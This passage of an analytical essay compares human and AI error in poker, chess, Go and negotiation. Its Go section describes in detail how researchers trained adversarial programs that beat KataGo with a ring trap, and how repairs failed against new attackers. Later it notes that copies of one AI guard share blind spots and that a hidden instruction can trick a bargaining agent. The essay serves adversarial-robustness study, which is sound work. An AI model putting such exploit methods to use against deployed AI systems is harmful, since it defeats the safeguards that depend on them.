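The first part computes a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified version of the game, in which similar hands count as the same and so do similar bets. Libratus played this version against itself an enormous number of times. At each decision, it compared the result of each possible action with its average result there, and in later games it more often chose the actions that had done better. Its average strategy over all the games gradually approaches an equilibrium of the simplified game.

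The second part runs during play. Late in a hand, few enough possibilities remain for a supercomputer to compute a much finer strategy that responds to the exact size of the opponent's bet. The supercomputer looks for a strategy that leaves the opponent no better off than under the blueprint, whatever cards the opponent holds.

The third part repaired the blueprint overnight. The professionals looked for bet sizes that Libratus handled badly, and each night the program calculated proper responses to the sizes that they had used most and that the blueprint covered worst. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, it patched the three most important holes every night. Libratus did almost nothing to exploit the players' habits, because doing so carries the risk shown in the Kuhn example.

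Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days in January 2017. They shared $200,000, divided partly according to how well each did, so they had a reason to concentrate, and they studied the program together throughout the match. They nearly drew level on the sixth day, then fell steadily behind. Libratus won $1,766,250 in chips, an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets. If the sides had been equal and the hands independent, luck would produce such a result about twice in 10,000 matches.

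For comparison, Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's usual win rate at around 50 mbb per hand. Brown, quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), recalled people saying they "literally did not believe it was possible" to beat top players by so much.

### Lapses or skill?

Libratus played close to equilibrium and hardly adapted to its opponents, so it must have won mostly because they made mistakes that lowered their expected winnings. The final margin does not show how many of those mistakes were lapses.

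Each professional played about 1,500 hands a day for 20 days, which left room for lapses. If a lapse cost ten big blinds on average, one in every 200 hands would account for 50 mbb per hand, about a third of the margin. To account for all of it, each player would have had to lapse once in every 68 hands, or 22 times a day. That seems too many for specialists who were playing for money and reviewing their games together.

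Matches between programs provide better evidence. Brown and Sandholm tested versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their previous champion. The blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb per hand (margin of error 15). The full program, which solved the later part of each hand as it played, won by 63 (margin of error 28). Neither version could get tired, so the gain of about 70 mbb, nearly half of Libratus's margin over the professionals, came from better strategy.

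An earlier match supports the same conclusion. In 2015 Claudico, also from Carnegie Mellon, played 80,000 hands against four professionals, including Kim and Les, and lost. Claudico was as tireless as Libratus, but Libratus played better two years later.

The professionals' behaviour also fits the explanation that Libratus won mainly through skill. They began to bet more aggressively early in the hand, and Tuomas Sandholm thought they were trying to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus calculated best. If fatigue had been their main problem, shorter sessions would have helped them more. Comparing each player's errors in the first and last hours of the day would give a firmer answer. On the available evidence, skill probably accounts for most of the margin and the players' lapses for a smaller part.

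### Six players and no guarantee

The guarantee holds only for two players. In one three-player game, each person shows heads or tails at the same moment, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and each averages zero. But if two of them always show heads, the third, still choosing at random, shows tails half the time and pays two dollars each time, losing an average of one dollar per round. The third player loses steadily despite keeping to an equilibrium strategy, even if the other two haven't conspired and don't know each other's habits.

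The proof fails with three or more players because it relies on Bob's gains being Alice's losses. In those games, one opponent's mistake may benefit another opponent at Alice's expense.

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus (2019), nevertheless won at six-player no-limit hold'em. It learned by playing against copies of itself and looked a limited number of moves ahead during each hand. In the main experiment, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time and won about 48 mbb per hand. No theorem guaranteed that it would win. Its success is evidence that its strategy was very good against these players, but it doesn't show that Pluribus would beat opponents who work together.

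### Language models at the poker table

Language models, unlike Libratus and Pluribus, were not built for poker, and their results show that a program can play poorly even though it never tires. Provost and colleagues had each of several models play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a specialised program that plays close to equilibrium, and used a statistical method to remove much of the luck. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb per hand. GPT-4, an older model, lost 1,362, about twice what a player would lose by folding whenever possible.

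| Player | Opponent | Result (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Four professionals | +147 |
| Slumbot, champion program of 2018 | GTO Wizard AI | −194 |
| GPT-4 | GTO Wizard AI | −1,362 |
| A player who always folds if possible | GTO Wizard AI | −646 |
| GPT-5.3 | GTO Wizard AI | −160 |
| GPT-5.5 | GTO Wizard AI | −132 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | GTO Wizard AI | −57 |

Some of the models' errors look like lapses. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. Other errors are strategic. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know to fold. Provost and colleagues think the misreadings explain only part of the gap. Their test also makes the models look better than they are, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its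 opponents and so does not exploit those who take an action too often or too rarely.

The last two rows come from *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), which introduces a program that reads the cards and the betting, selects relevant advice from a library written by experienced players, and restricts the model to sensible actions. With this program, GPT-5.5's losses fell by more than half, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 204 to 80. Claude had once held three fours and described its hand as "complete air", meaning that it had nothing. The program prevents such misreadings, but it also supplies expert strategy that the model may not have been able to apply by itself, so the improvement comes from both fewer lapses and more skill, in unknown proportions.

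Another remedy is to let the model consult a solver, a program that calculates how to play. Lin (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players*, found that this worked much better than extra training, which improved a model's reasoning about poker but left its play inaccurate.

A program can also play consistently and still play badly. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tested three small models on Kuhn poker and four other simple games, with the randomness in the models' output turned off. It examined 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which an equilibrium player would vary its action with the situation. In ten of them, the model took the same action every time. The study also prompted the models to state beliefs about the opponent's hidden cards or pieces, and their actions matched those beliefs little better than chance. An opponent could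 exploit these weaknesses repeatedly.

Language models can win by far more against one another than Libratus did. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands in pairs, with each set of deals played twice and the seats exchanged. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 466 mbb per hand, and GPT-5 mini came last, losing 949. Grok 4 finished third although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Most of its profit came from large wins over weak opponents, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. A player's total in such a tournament depends heavily on its opponents' mistakes.

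The same models played chess, and the weaker ones attempted more illegal moves as their games went on. Models do not tire, but their play can still get worse during a long game, perhaps because the list of moves has grown long or the position has become unfamiliar. Their opponents benefit much as they would from a person's fatigue.

All these tests used models from May 2026 or earlier. Models' losses to near-equilibrium programs have shrunk quickly, so newer models may well play better.

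### What makes chess players blunder

Chess shows human error more directly, because computers have worked out the exact result of every position with six or fewer pieces, including kings and pawns. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, collected such positions from about 200 million online games between amateurs and a million tournament games between strong players. The positions included 24.6 million decisions by the amateurs and 880,000 by the tournament players. The study counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss.

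They then asked whether the player's skill, the time left on the clock or the difficulty of the position best predicts a blunder. Their simplest measure of difficulty, β, is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 10 of a position's 20 legal moves are blunders, β is 0.5, and a player who moved at random would blunder half the time.

Real players do much better than that, and a simple formula describes how much. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The chance of a blunder is then

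β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players, which gives these rates:

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs blunder | Tournament players blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Skill helps at every level of difficulty, but difficulty matters more. Tournament players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of moves were wrong than amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were wrong.

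Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict whether a player had blundered. Exactly half the decisions in the set were blunders, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 55% of the time when given only the players' ratings, 53% when given only the time left, and 75% when given only the difficulty of the position. Adding ratings and time to difficulty made no further difference.

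Blunders cluster in positions where the right move is hard to find. If most were lapses, one would expect more of them in easy positions, where a rested player knows what to do. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, which suggests a blind spot that comes with experience. Blunders in easy positions are the most likely to be lapses, and the table shows that they do happen.

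The study is a limited test of fatigue. It recorded the time on the clock, not how long the player had been awake or how many games came before. The timed games allowed each player three minutes in all, so they cannot show how an hour of thought would affect play. Ratings were poor predictors of single moves partly because the positions varied so much. When the researchers compared players in the same position, ratings alone gave 62% accuracy.

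A difference in error rate that is hard to see in any single move can decide a large share of games. By the defender's formula, a player with a 1% chance of a serious error on each move has a 51% chance of making at least one in 70 moves. If the chance per move is 0.5%, that falls to 30%.

### Chess with a piece missing

The best chess engines have been far stronger than human players for years, so another win on equal terms would show little. Games at odds, in which the engine starts without a knight, a rook or even its queen, are more informative. The human starts in a position they should win with correct play. With the larger handicaps, the engine can win only if the human makes mistakes, and the size of the handicap roughly measures how serious those mistakes are.

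Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, has special versions for playing at a material disadvantage, which are available on the website Lichess. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a match in which Leela gave an extra rook to each of 17 players, whose average rating was 2166. The players had 90 minutes for the game plus 30 seconds per move, enough time for careful thought, and could win prizes for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed, playing up to 12 games at once on a home computer. It won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

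The Leela report attributes the engine's wins to complicated tactics and rarely to obvious blunders. Strong players can usually solve such problems if they have enough time, but Leela kept producing new ones until they missed something. No human won with an accuracy score below 97%, and some lost with scores of 90 to 92%. (Lichess bases the score on how much each move reduces a player's winning chances, so anyone who lets a won game slip is bound to score lower.)

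Even far stronger players usually lose when they have less time. Grandmasters from the world's top 50 played Leela in blitz games, starting a rook ahead, with three minutes each and two seconds added per move. Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run these versions of Leela, estimates that switching from slow chess to blitz lowers people's performance at rook odds by about 600 rating points. A 400-point lead gives a player an expected score of about 91%. Thinking time therefore strongly affects the result of a whole game, even though a few more seconds on the clock did little to predict mistakes on single moves in the blunder study.

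Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, played the chess engine Leela with three different handicaps. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost 14 to 2 with an extra knight and 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook. He drew the match in which he had an extra queen, which was played at an even faster speed.

In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the results. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against international masters and grandmasters, so Kaufman allowed them an extra second per move. In more than 400 further games at that speed, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The runner-up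 lost by 32 to 25. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which gave people many chances to go wrong. Kaufman notes in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that simple tactics decided some of the games and an accumulation of small errors decided others.

The history of the engines suggests that these results took more than making few mistakes and waiting for human ones. Komodo, another very strong engine that does not tire, won only 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three earlier matches against grandmasters who had an extra knight, according to Marcogio9 (2024), in *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games*. For the first year, Leela's odds versions used the ordinary engine with a setting that made it treat its opponent as weaker. Volunteers then trained new networks for particular handicaps, and these proved much stronger, as *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* recounts. The gain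 came from skill at steering the game towards positions where people go wrong. In the blunder study's terms, the engine raises β. If it can move a tournament player from positions where half the moves are wrong to positions where 90% are, the fitted curve predicts eight times as many blunders, however alert the player is.

The humans who won in Jerusalem instead exchanged pieces and headed for simple endings, where their extra material was enough to win and there were fewer ways to lose that advantage. Hutchins's advice to companies is similar, since a network with fewer routes between its machines gives a tired analyst fewer chances to make a serious mistake.

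## Go: consistent play with a repeatable weakness

Leela wins at odds by steering people into positions where they make mistakes. Weak players can do the same to a far stronger program. The best-studied case is KataGo, the strongest Go program the public can download. It plays well above the best professionals, yet it has repeatedly lost to one trick that a beginner would spot.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one large group can decide the game.

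KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. It also searches ahead, and each position it examines counts as one "visit". *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo plays like a weak professional with no search, and that above about 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

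### The ring

The attacker first places a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside while KataGo plays elsewhere, and captures the whole ring by filling the empty points next to it.

KataGo could easily stop this, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the attacker set up the inner group at move 20 and began the outer wall at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring just before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

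### How a program found the trick

KataGo learned Go mainly by playing about 57 million games against itself. Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program on games against a fixed version of KataGo. When the attacking program looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network about any position but had no access to the network's internal settings.

The attacking program started with random play and would have lost every game to the full KataGo, so it began against an early, weak version and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning more than half its games. After that, the researchers gave KataGo more and more search.

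The researchers' first attacker used a different trick. It got KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass when ending the game meant losing it. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against the corrected program, and it found the ring. Schell's tiger teams had a similar experience with Honeywell's corrections.

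The new attacker needed about a million games and 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. It used 600 visits per move in these tests against KataGo without the added rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo takes more than an hour per move at 10 million visits on a good home computer, so extra search is not a practical way to fix the weakness.

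The attacker was bad at ordinary Go, earning a novice's rank in more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS. It also made mistakes in carrying out its own plan. In four of ten lost games that the researchers examined, it could have captured the ring but let KataGo save it. Neither skill at ordinary Go nor consistency explains its results.

KataGo's error is systematic, and more search does not always correct it. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had gone wrong with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. More search did help against an earlier version of the attack, where 500,000 visits corrected eight of ten mistakes that KataGo had made with 1,600. In another test, changing the colour of a single stone to break the ring hardly affected the game but sharply changed many KataGo versions' estimates.

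### A person uses it without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then used the trick without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

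The trick also works on other programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, a separate Go program, at 100,000 visits per move, and other people have used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The attacking program did less well against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though a novice would normally expect to win none.

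### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version searching only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 visits per move.

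Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. First, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. Second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's. They then trained new attackers against each program.

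| Repair | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Same version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new attackers | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
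| Same program | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks are variations on the ring. People find them nearly alike and equally easy to stop, but a program that had learned to resist one version often failed against the next.

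Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reports that attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three repaired programs. The programs used different amounts of search in those tests, so the figures can't be used to rank the repairs. The attack that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The repairs made attacks harder and require more computation, but none stopped every new attacker.

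The nine-round repair also seems to have made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. When both versions used 4,096 visits, the unrepaired one won 66% of games. An organisation that trains a program hard against known tricks may have to accept weaker play in ordinary games.

### Has anyone closed the gap?

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a later program that combines KataGo's type of network with transformer layers. This design cut the original attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. The paper leaves other attack strategies to future work, and the earlier repairs had also seemed to work until someone trained a new attacker.

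The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. That month, KataGo's developers released the first in a series of larger, stronger networks, and development has continued since. Those networks may defend better against the ring, but their stronger ordinary play is not evidence that they do.

A match in July 2026 showed a different way to beat KataGo. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game and won the next two (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). He started each game with two extra stones. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns.

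The two stones were worth about 17 points, and in the second game Shin planned to keep as much of that lead as he could. He chose a long opening sequence that filled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. The game took 299 moves and nearly five hours. He won it by 4.5 points and the third game by 11.5. Like the chess players who beat Leela in Jerusalem, he did well by simplifying the game.

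Shin needed a head start of two stones, while Pelrine, a much weaker player, could give his opponent nine. The comparison is rough because the programs and conditions differed, but it suggests how much exploiting a blind spot can help. 羊城晚报 adds that when an AI leaves a threatened group undefended, human opponents assume it has an answer and avoid the fight. Players who assumed this of KataGo would not have tried the ring, even if they could have won with it.

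### A good record is not a guarantee

KataGo's play, unlike an equilibrium strategy, comes with no guarantee against an opponent who has studied it. In theory, idealised forms of self-play approach an equilibrium, but KataGo has trained on only a tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10^172 possible positions. Strong players rarely build large rings of stones, so KataGo seldom had to evaluate one in self-play.

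One can put a lower limit on how far KataGo falls short. Let u(s, b) be the share of games that strategy s wins against opponent b when the players alternate colours. A perfect strategy would win at least half its games against anyone. The *exploitability* of s is the gap between that half and its result against its worst possible opponent:

1/2 − min u(s, b), taking the minimum over all opponents b.

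At 4,096 visits, KataGo won only 2.7% of its games against the ring attacker. Its exploitability is therefore at least 47.3 percentage points out of a possible 50.

Ordinary ratings hide this weakness because they are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. But the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors.

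Researchers disagree about the cause. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that its type of network learns to use local features to judge whether a group is safe, a method that fails on large rings. The vision transformer shared the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play itself, or perhaps deep learning in general. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of their work, Wu replied that the attack on the transformer was still a ring attack. The poker methods behind Libratus might find such weaknesses during training, but nobody has yet shown that they would produce a Go program that is as strong as KataGo and free of these weaknesses.

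Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Adam Gleave, who led the research, now calls them "typically superhuman". This distinction matters to a human opponent only if they know what the worst cases are.

### Could a defender find the trick in time?

One objection is that a program, not Pelrine, discovered the ring by playing. The program played a million games, used the equivalent of six years of computing on one graphics processor, and practised against a copy of KataGo that never changed. A company facing an unfamiliar AI attacker has none of these advantages.

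The objection is right about how the weakness was discovered. Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had used the ring trick. If thousands of skilled people missed it over several years, one defender is unlikely to find its equivalent during an attack.

But only one person or group has to find the weakness, and they can do it beforehand. Pelrine learned the trick from game records, and players online later found new kinds of ring that KataGo's developers added to its training. Chess professionals also prepare with computers and still have to win the game themselves. A security team could use a trick against an AI attacker if somebody had already found it on a copy of the same model and published instructions.

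Instructions for exploiting an AI's weakness can go out of date. The original attack failed against the retrained KataGo, and an AI attacker's owner may change models without telling anyone. Defenders therefore can't count on having an exploit that works. They would do better to test likely attacking models in advance, share what they find, and keep defences that don't depend on an exploit.

### Copies share their blind spots

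A program that never lapses can still have a blind spot, and its consistency makes the blind spot easier to exploit because an attacker can trigger the same error repeatedly. More skill may not help. One early version of KataGo was far weaker than the later versions, yet it became harder for the attacker to beat as the attack developed. When it was ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, much as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack.

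The risk grows when many organisations run the same program. Suppose 1,000 companies each rely on a guard, and any given trick has a 5% chance of fooling a guard. If the guards are people with unrelated weaknesses, a trick fools about 50 of them. If the guards are copies of one program, a trick usually fools none, but one time in 20 it fools all 1,000.

The average is 50 in both cases, but an attacker with a copy of the program can test tricks in private and use only those that work. With 20 unrelated tricks, the attacker has a 64% chance of finding at least one that beats every company. The same applies to copies of an attacking program that defenders have studied, or to bargaining agents that one hidden instruction can trick.

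Using programs from different makers reduces the risk, but the programs can still share a weakness. The attacker that won 97% of its games against KataGo won only 6% against Leela Zero, so a trick tuned to one program may work far less often against another. But the two programs learned Go in similar ways, and Pelrine beat both with a ring.

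## Negotiation: whether consistent bargainers get better deals

Unlike in two-player poker, where one player's loss is the other's gain, both sides can gain from a negotiation, and either can walk away from bad terms. A bargainer's mistake may therefore give the other side a better deal, or it may leave both sides worse off.

### What a mistake costs

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a house sale as its test. The seller will accept no less than $225,000, the buyer will pay no more than $235,000, and each knows only their own limit, or *reservation price*. Any price between the two limits leaves both better off than no sale, and negotiators call this range the *zone of possible agreement*. The sale creates a total gain of $10,000, the *surplus*, and the price determines how the two sides split it. At $230,000 each side gains $5,000, while at $225,000 the buyer gains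 the full $10,000.

A seller who settles for $226,000 gives the buyer $4,000 more than an even split would. One who agrees to $224,000 should have walked away. One who insists on $236,000 loses the sale for both of them. The two may also overlook a useful trade. If moving out a month later is worth $3,000 to the seller and costs the buyer $1,000, agreeing to it adds $2,000 to the surplus, but one of them has to bring it up.

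An equilibrium strategy can guarantee a good result in two-player poker, but no strategy can in a negotiation, because the other side can always walk out. This risk also makes steadiness valuable. Suppose the seller makes a single final offer. A steady seller who always asks $233,000 gains $8,000 each time. An erratic seller who is equally likely to ask $229,000, $233,000 or $237,000 asks the same price on average but gains an average of only $4,000, because the buyer refuses the highest price. However, steadiness helps only a seller who has judged the buyer's limit well, since one who always asked $236,000 would never sell.

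In the studies below, a bargainer's skill shows in their average result. The closest these studies come to measuring consistency is low variance, which means that results differ little from one negotiation to the next. Predictability is how well the other side can guess what a bargainer will do. A seller who accepts any price of $229,000 or more may get steady results, but a buyer who works this out will offer exactly $229,000.

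### Do AI agents get better deals than people?

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business-school students bargained with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In the first exercise, they haggled over the price of a property, and GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus across 68 deals. The second exercise was a job offer with seven issues to settle, and the students had just been coached in this kind of negotiation. They took 53.8% of the surplus across 40 deals, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

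The first result may overstate GPT-5's skill. GPT-5 was always the buyer and the students were always the sellers, so the result includes any advantage of being the buyer. Both figures also leave out the 7 to 8% of negotiations that ended without a deal.

In another job negotiation, Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of students with pairs of identical AI agents. The 23 student pairs achieved 87.4% of the possible surplus on average. GPT-5 pairs achieved 96.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 pairs also did significantly better than the students. Claude Opus 4.5 pairs achieved 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs 75.4%, both significantly worse. The differences between the models most likely come from skill, since none of them tires. When an added program helped the models track the other side's wishes and plan each message, none did significantly worse than the students.

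*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also compared people with AI without having them play each other. In its game, three players trade coloured chips over nine turns. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90 cents, both gain when the first trades a blue chip for the second's green one. In the experiment, 216 people played in groups of three. Groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game, then played from the same starting positions.

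A Bayesian agent estimates how likely the others are to accept each possible trade, multiplies that chance by its own gain, and proposes the trade with the highest result. After each answer, it rules out any private values that the answer contradicts. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the maximum joint gain and the better language model, GPT-4o, achieved 62%. Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80%, depending on the number of colours.

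The Bayesian agents made greedy offers that were refused more often than anyone else's, but their calculations more than made up for this, and they did best overall. They lost only a turn when an offer was refused, much as some attackers lose very little when an attempt fails. The language models made modest offers, which other models usually accepted. The Bayesian agents might have done less well against people, who sometimes refuse a profitable trade because it seems unfair.

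### Do fewer errors bring a bigger share?

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, with no human participants. In each, a seller and a buyer negotiated a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The agents had instructions to refuse any contract that would lose them money.

The older, smaller models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba often agreed to contracts that lost them money. This happened to one side in 19.2% of negotiations between copies of the same model, and in 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Usually the buyer agreed to pay more than the goods would bring in. The three companies' best models made no such contracts.

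If avoiding errors decided who got the better deal, these three models should have done about equally well against one another. They did not:

| Model | Average share of surplus as buyer | Average share of surplus as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |

Only three of these 1,440 negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Qwen3-Max almost always avoided a loss but still gave away most of the surplus, so an agent that never accepts a loss may still end up far from a good deal. Gemini did better, partly by opening with aggressive demands.

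Liang and Xu also told the agents how much each side would lose from delay, and buyers got a much larger share when sellers were the impatient ones. The study's four main factors together explained only 15% of the variation in buyers' shares, and this setting accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

An agent might benefit from not getting tired, because it can repeat the same demand in the tenth round as firmly as in the first. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it held out longer than GPT-5-mini did in the reverse pairing, and made an average profit of $931 compared with $680. But a rested person could also hold out, and delay reduces the gains from a deal. In negotiations between identical models, agents achieved 95% of the possible surplus before delay costs and only 66% after them. Theory predicts agreement after an average of 1.25 rounds, but the agents took almost three.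 In practice, a round between two programs may last only seconds, so the loss from delay could be much smaller.

Software does not necessarily have lower variance than people, either. Shah and colleagues compared human results for the house sale with those of four small OpenAI models, each bargaining with a copy of itself 100 times. Both the people and the models had a typical price, but the people stayed closer to theirs. When the two sides exchanged only numbers, the middle half of the human prices fell within a range less than $1,000 wide, while the models' ranges were $1,600 to $2,100 wide.

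Having a model bargain with a copy of itself cannot show whether consistent bargainers get better deals. Whatever the buyer gains the seller loses, so across both roles the model averages exactly half the surplus, however consistent it is.

The best case for consistency comes from an international competition that MIT researchers ran in February 2025. Entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with one another over a chair, a lease and a job. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes about 120,000 of these negotiations, and MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports a final count of over 180,000.

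The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each of its nearly 400 negotiations in the same careful way, working out its goals, the importance of each issue, the other side's likely priorities and when it would walk away. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the top 7% of agents for the value it claimed. Walsh points out in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that agents can follow advice to prepare this way with unusual consistency over hundreds or thousands of negotiations.

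But NegoMate's opponents didn't tire either. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini with the same low randomness, and only the instructions differed. NegoMate beat them because it had better instructions. Nobody tested a version that skipped its preparation one time in ten, so the competition doesn't show how much NegoMate gained by preparing every time.

An agent can also follow a bad strategy consistently. One entrant told an agent called The Art of the Deal to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value overall. Across the competition, friendlier agents reached more deals, while more assertive ones got better terms when they reached one.

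None of these studies changed an agent's rate of lapses while holding its skill constant, so none shows that consistency by itself increased an agent's share. They show that avoiding serious errors prevents losses, but that agents that rarely make them can still get very different deals.

### What predictability costs

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 students at the University of Osaka divided 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4. The first player proposed a split, which the second player could accept or answer with a counteroffer. If the first player refused the counteroffer, they made a final offer. Each delay cut the first player's share to 60% of its value and the second player's to 40%. Each student played ten rounds.

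When GPT-5.4 moved first, it almost always offered 40 points, including in 128 of 130 games in the standard version, even though it ran at its default level of randomness. Students could not have exploited this predictability even if they had known about it in advance. If a student refused, even the whole 100 points would be worth only 40 after the delay, so the best response was to accept.

GPT-5.4 was easier to exploit when it moved second. Fu and colleagues separately gave it every possible opening offer 100 times and recorded how often it accepted. When it refused, it usually proposed that the first player take 60 points, which the delay would cut to 36. A first player who knew this and always accepted the counteroffer could expect roughly these results:

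| Points offered to GPT-5.4 | Chance that it accepts | First player's average points |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48 |
| 30 | 62% | 57 |
| 34 | 84% | 61 |
| 38 | 98% | 61 |

For example, if the first player offers 30 points, GPT-5.4 accepts with probability 0.62. The first player gets 70 points if it accepts and 36 if it refuses, for an average of 0.62 × 70 + 0.38 × 36 ≈ 57. An offer between 34 and 38 averages about 11 points more than an even split.

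In the standard version, GPT-5.4 also made the mistake of refusing 20 of the students' 130 opening offers. Each time, its counteroffer would have left it with fewer points than it had turned down. For example, after refusing 24 points, it would typically ask to keep 40, which the delay would reduce to 16. People often did the same, perhaps to punish an unfair offer. Refusing can make sense if it teaches an opponent to offer more next time, but GPT-5.4 had no memory of earlier rounds.

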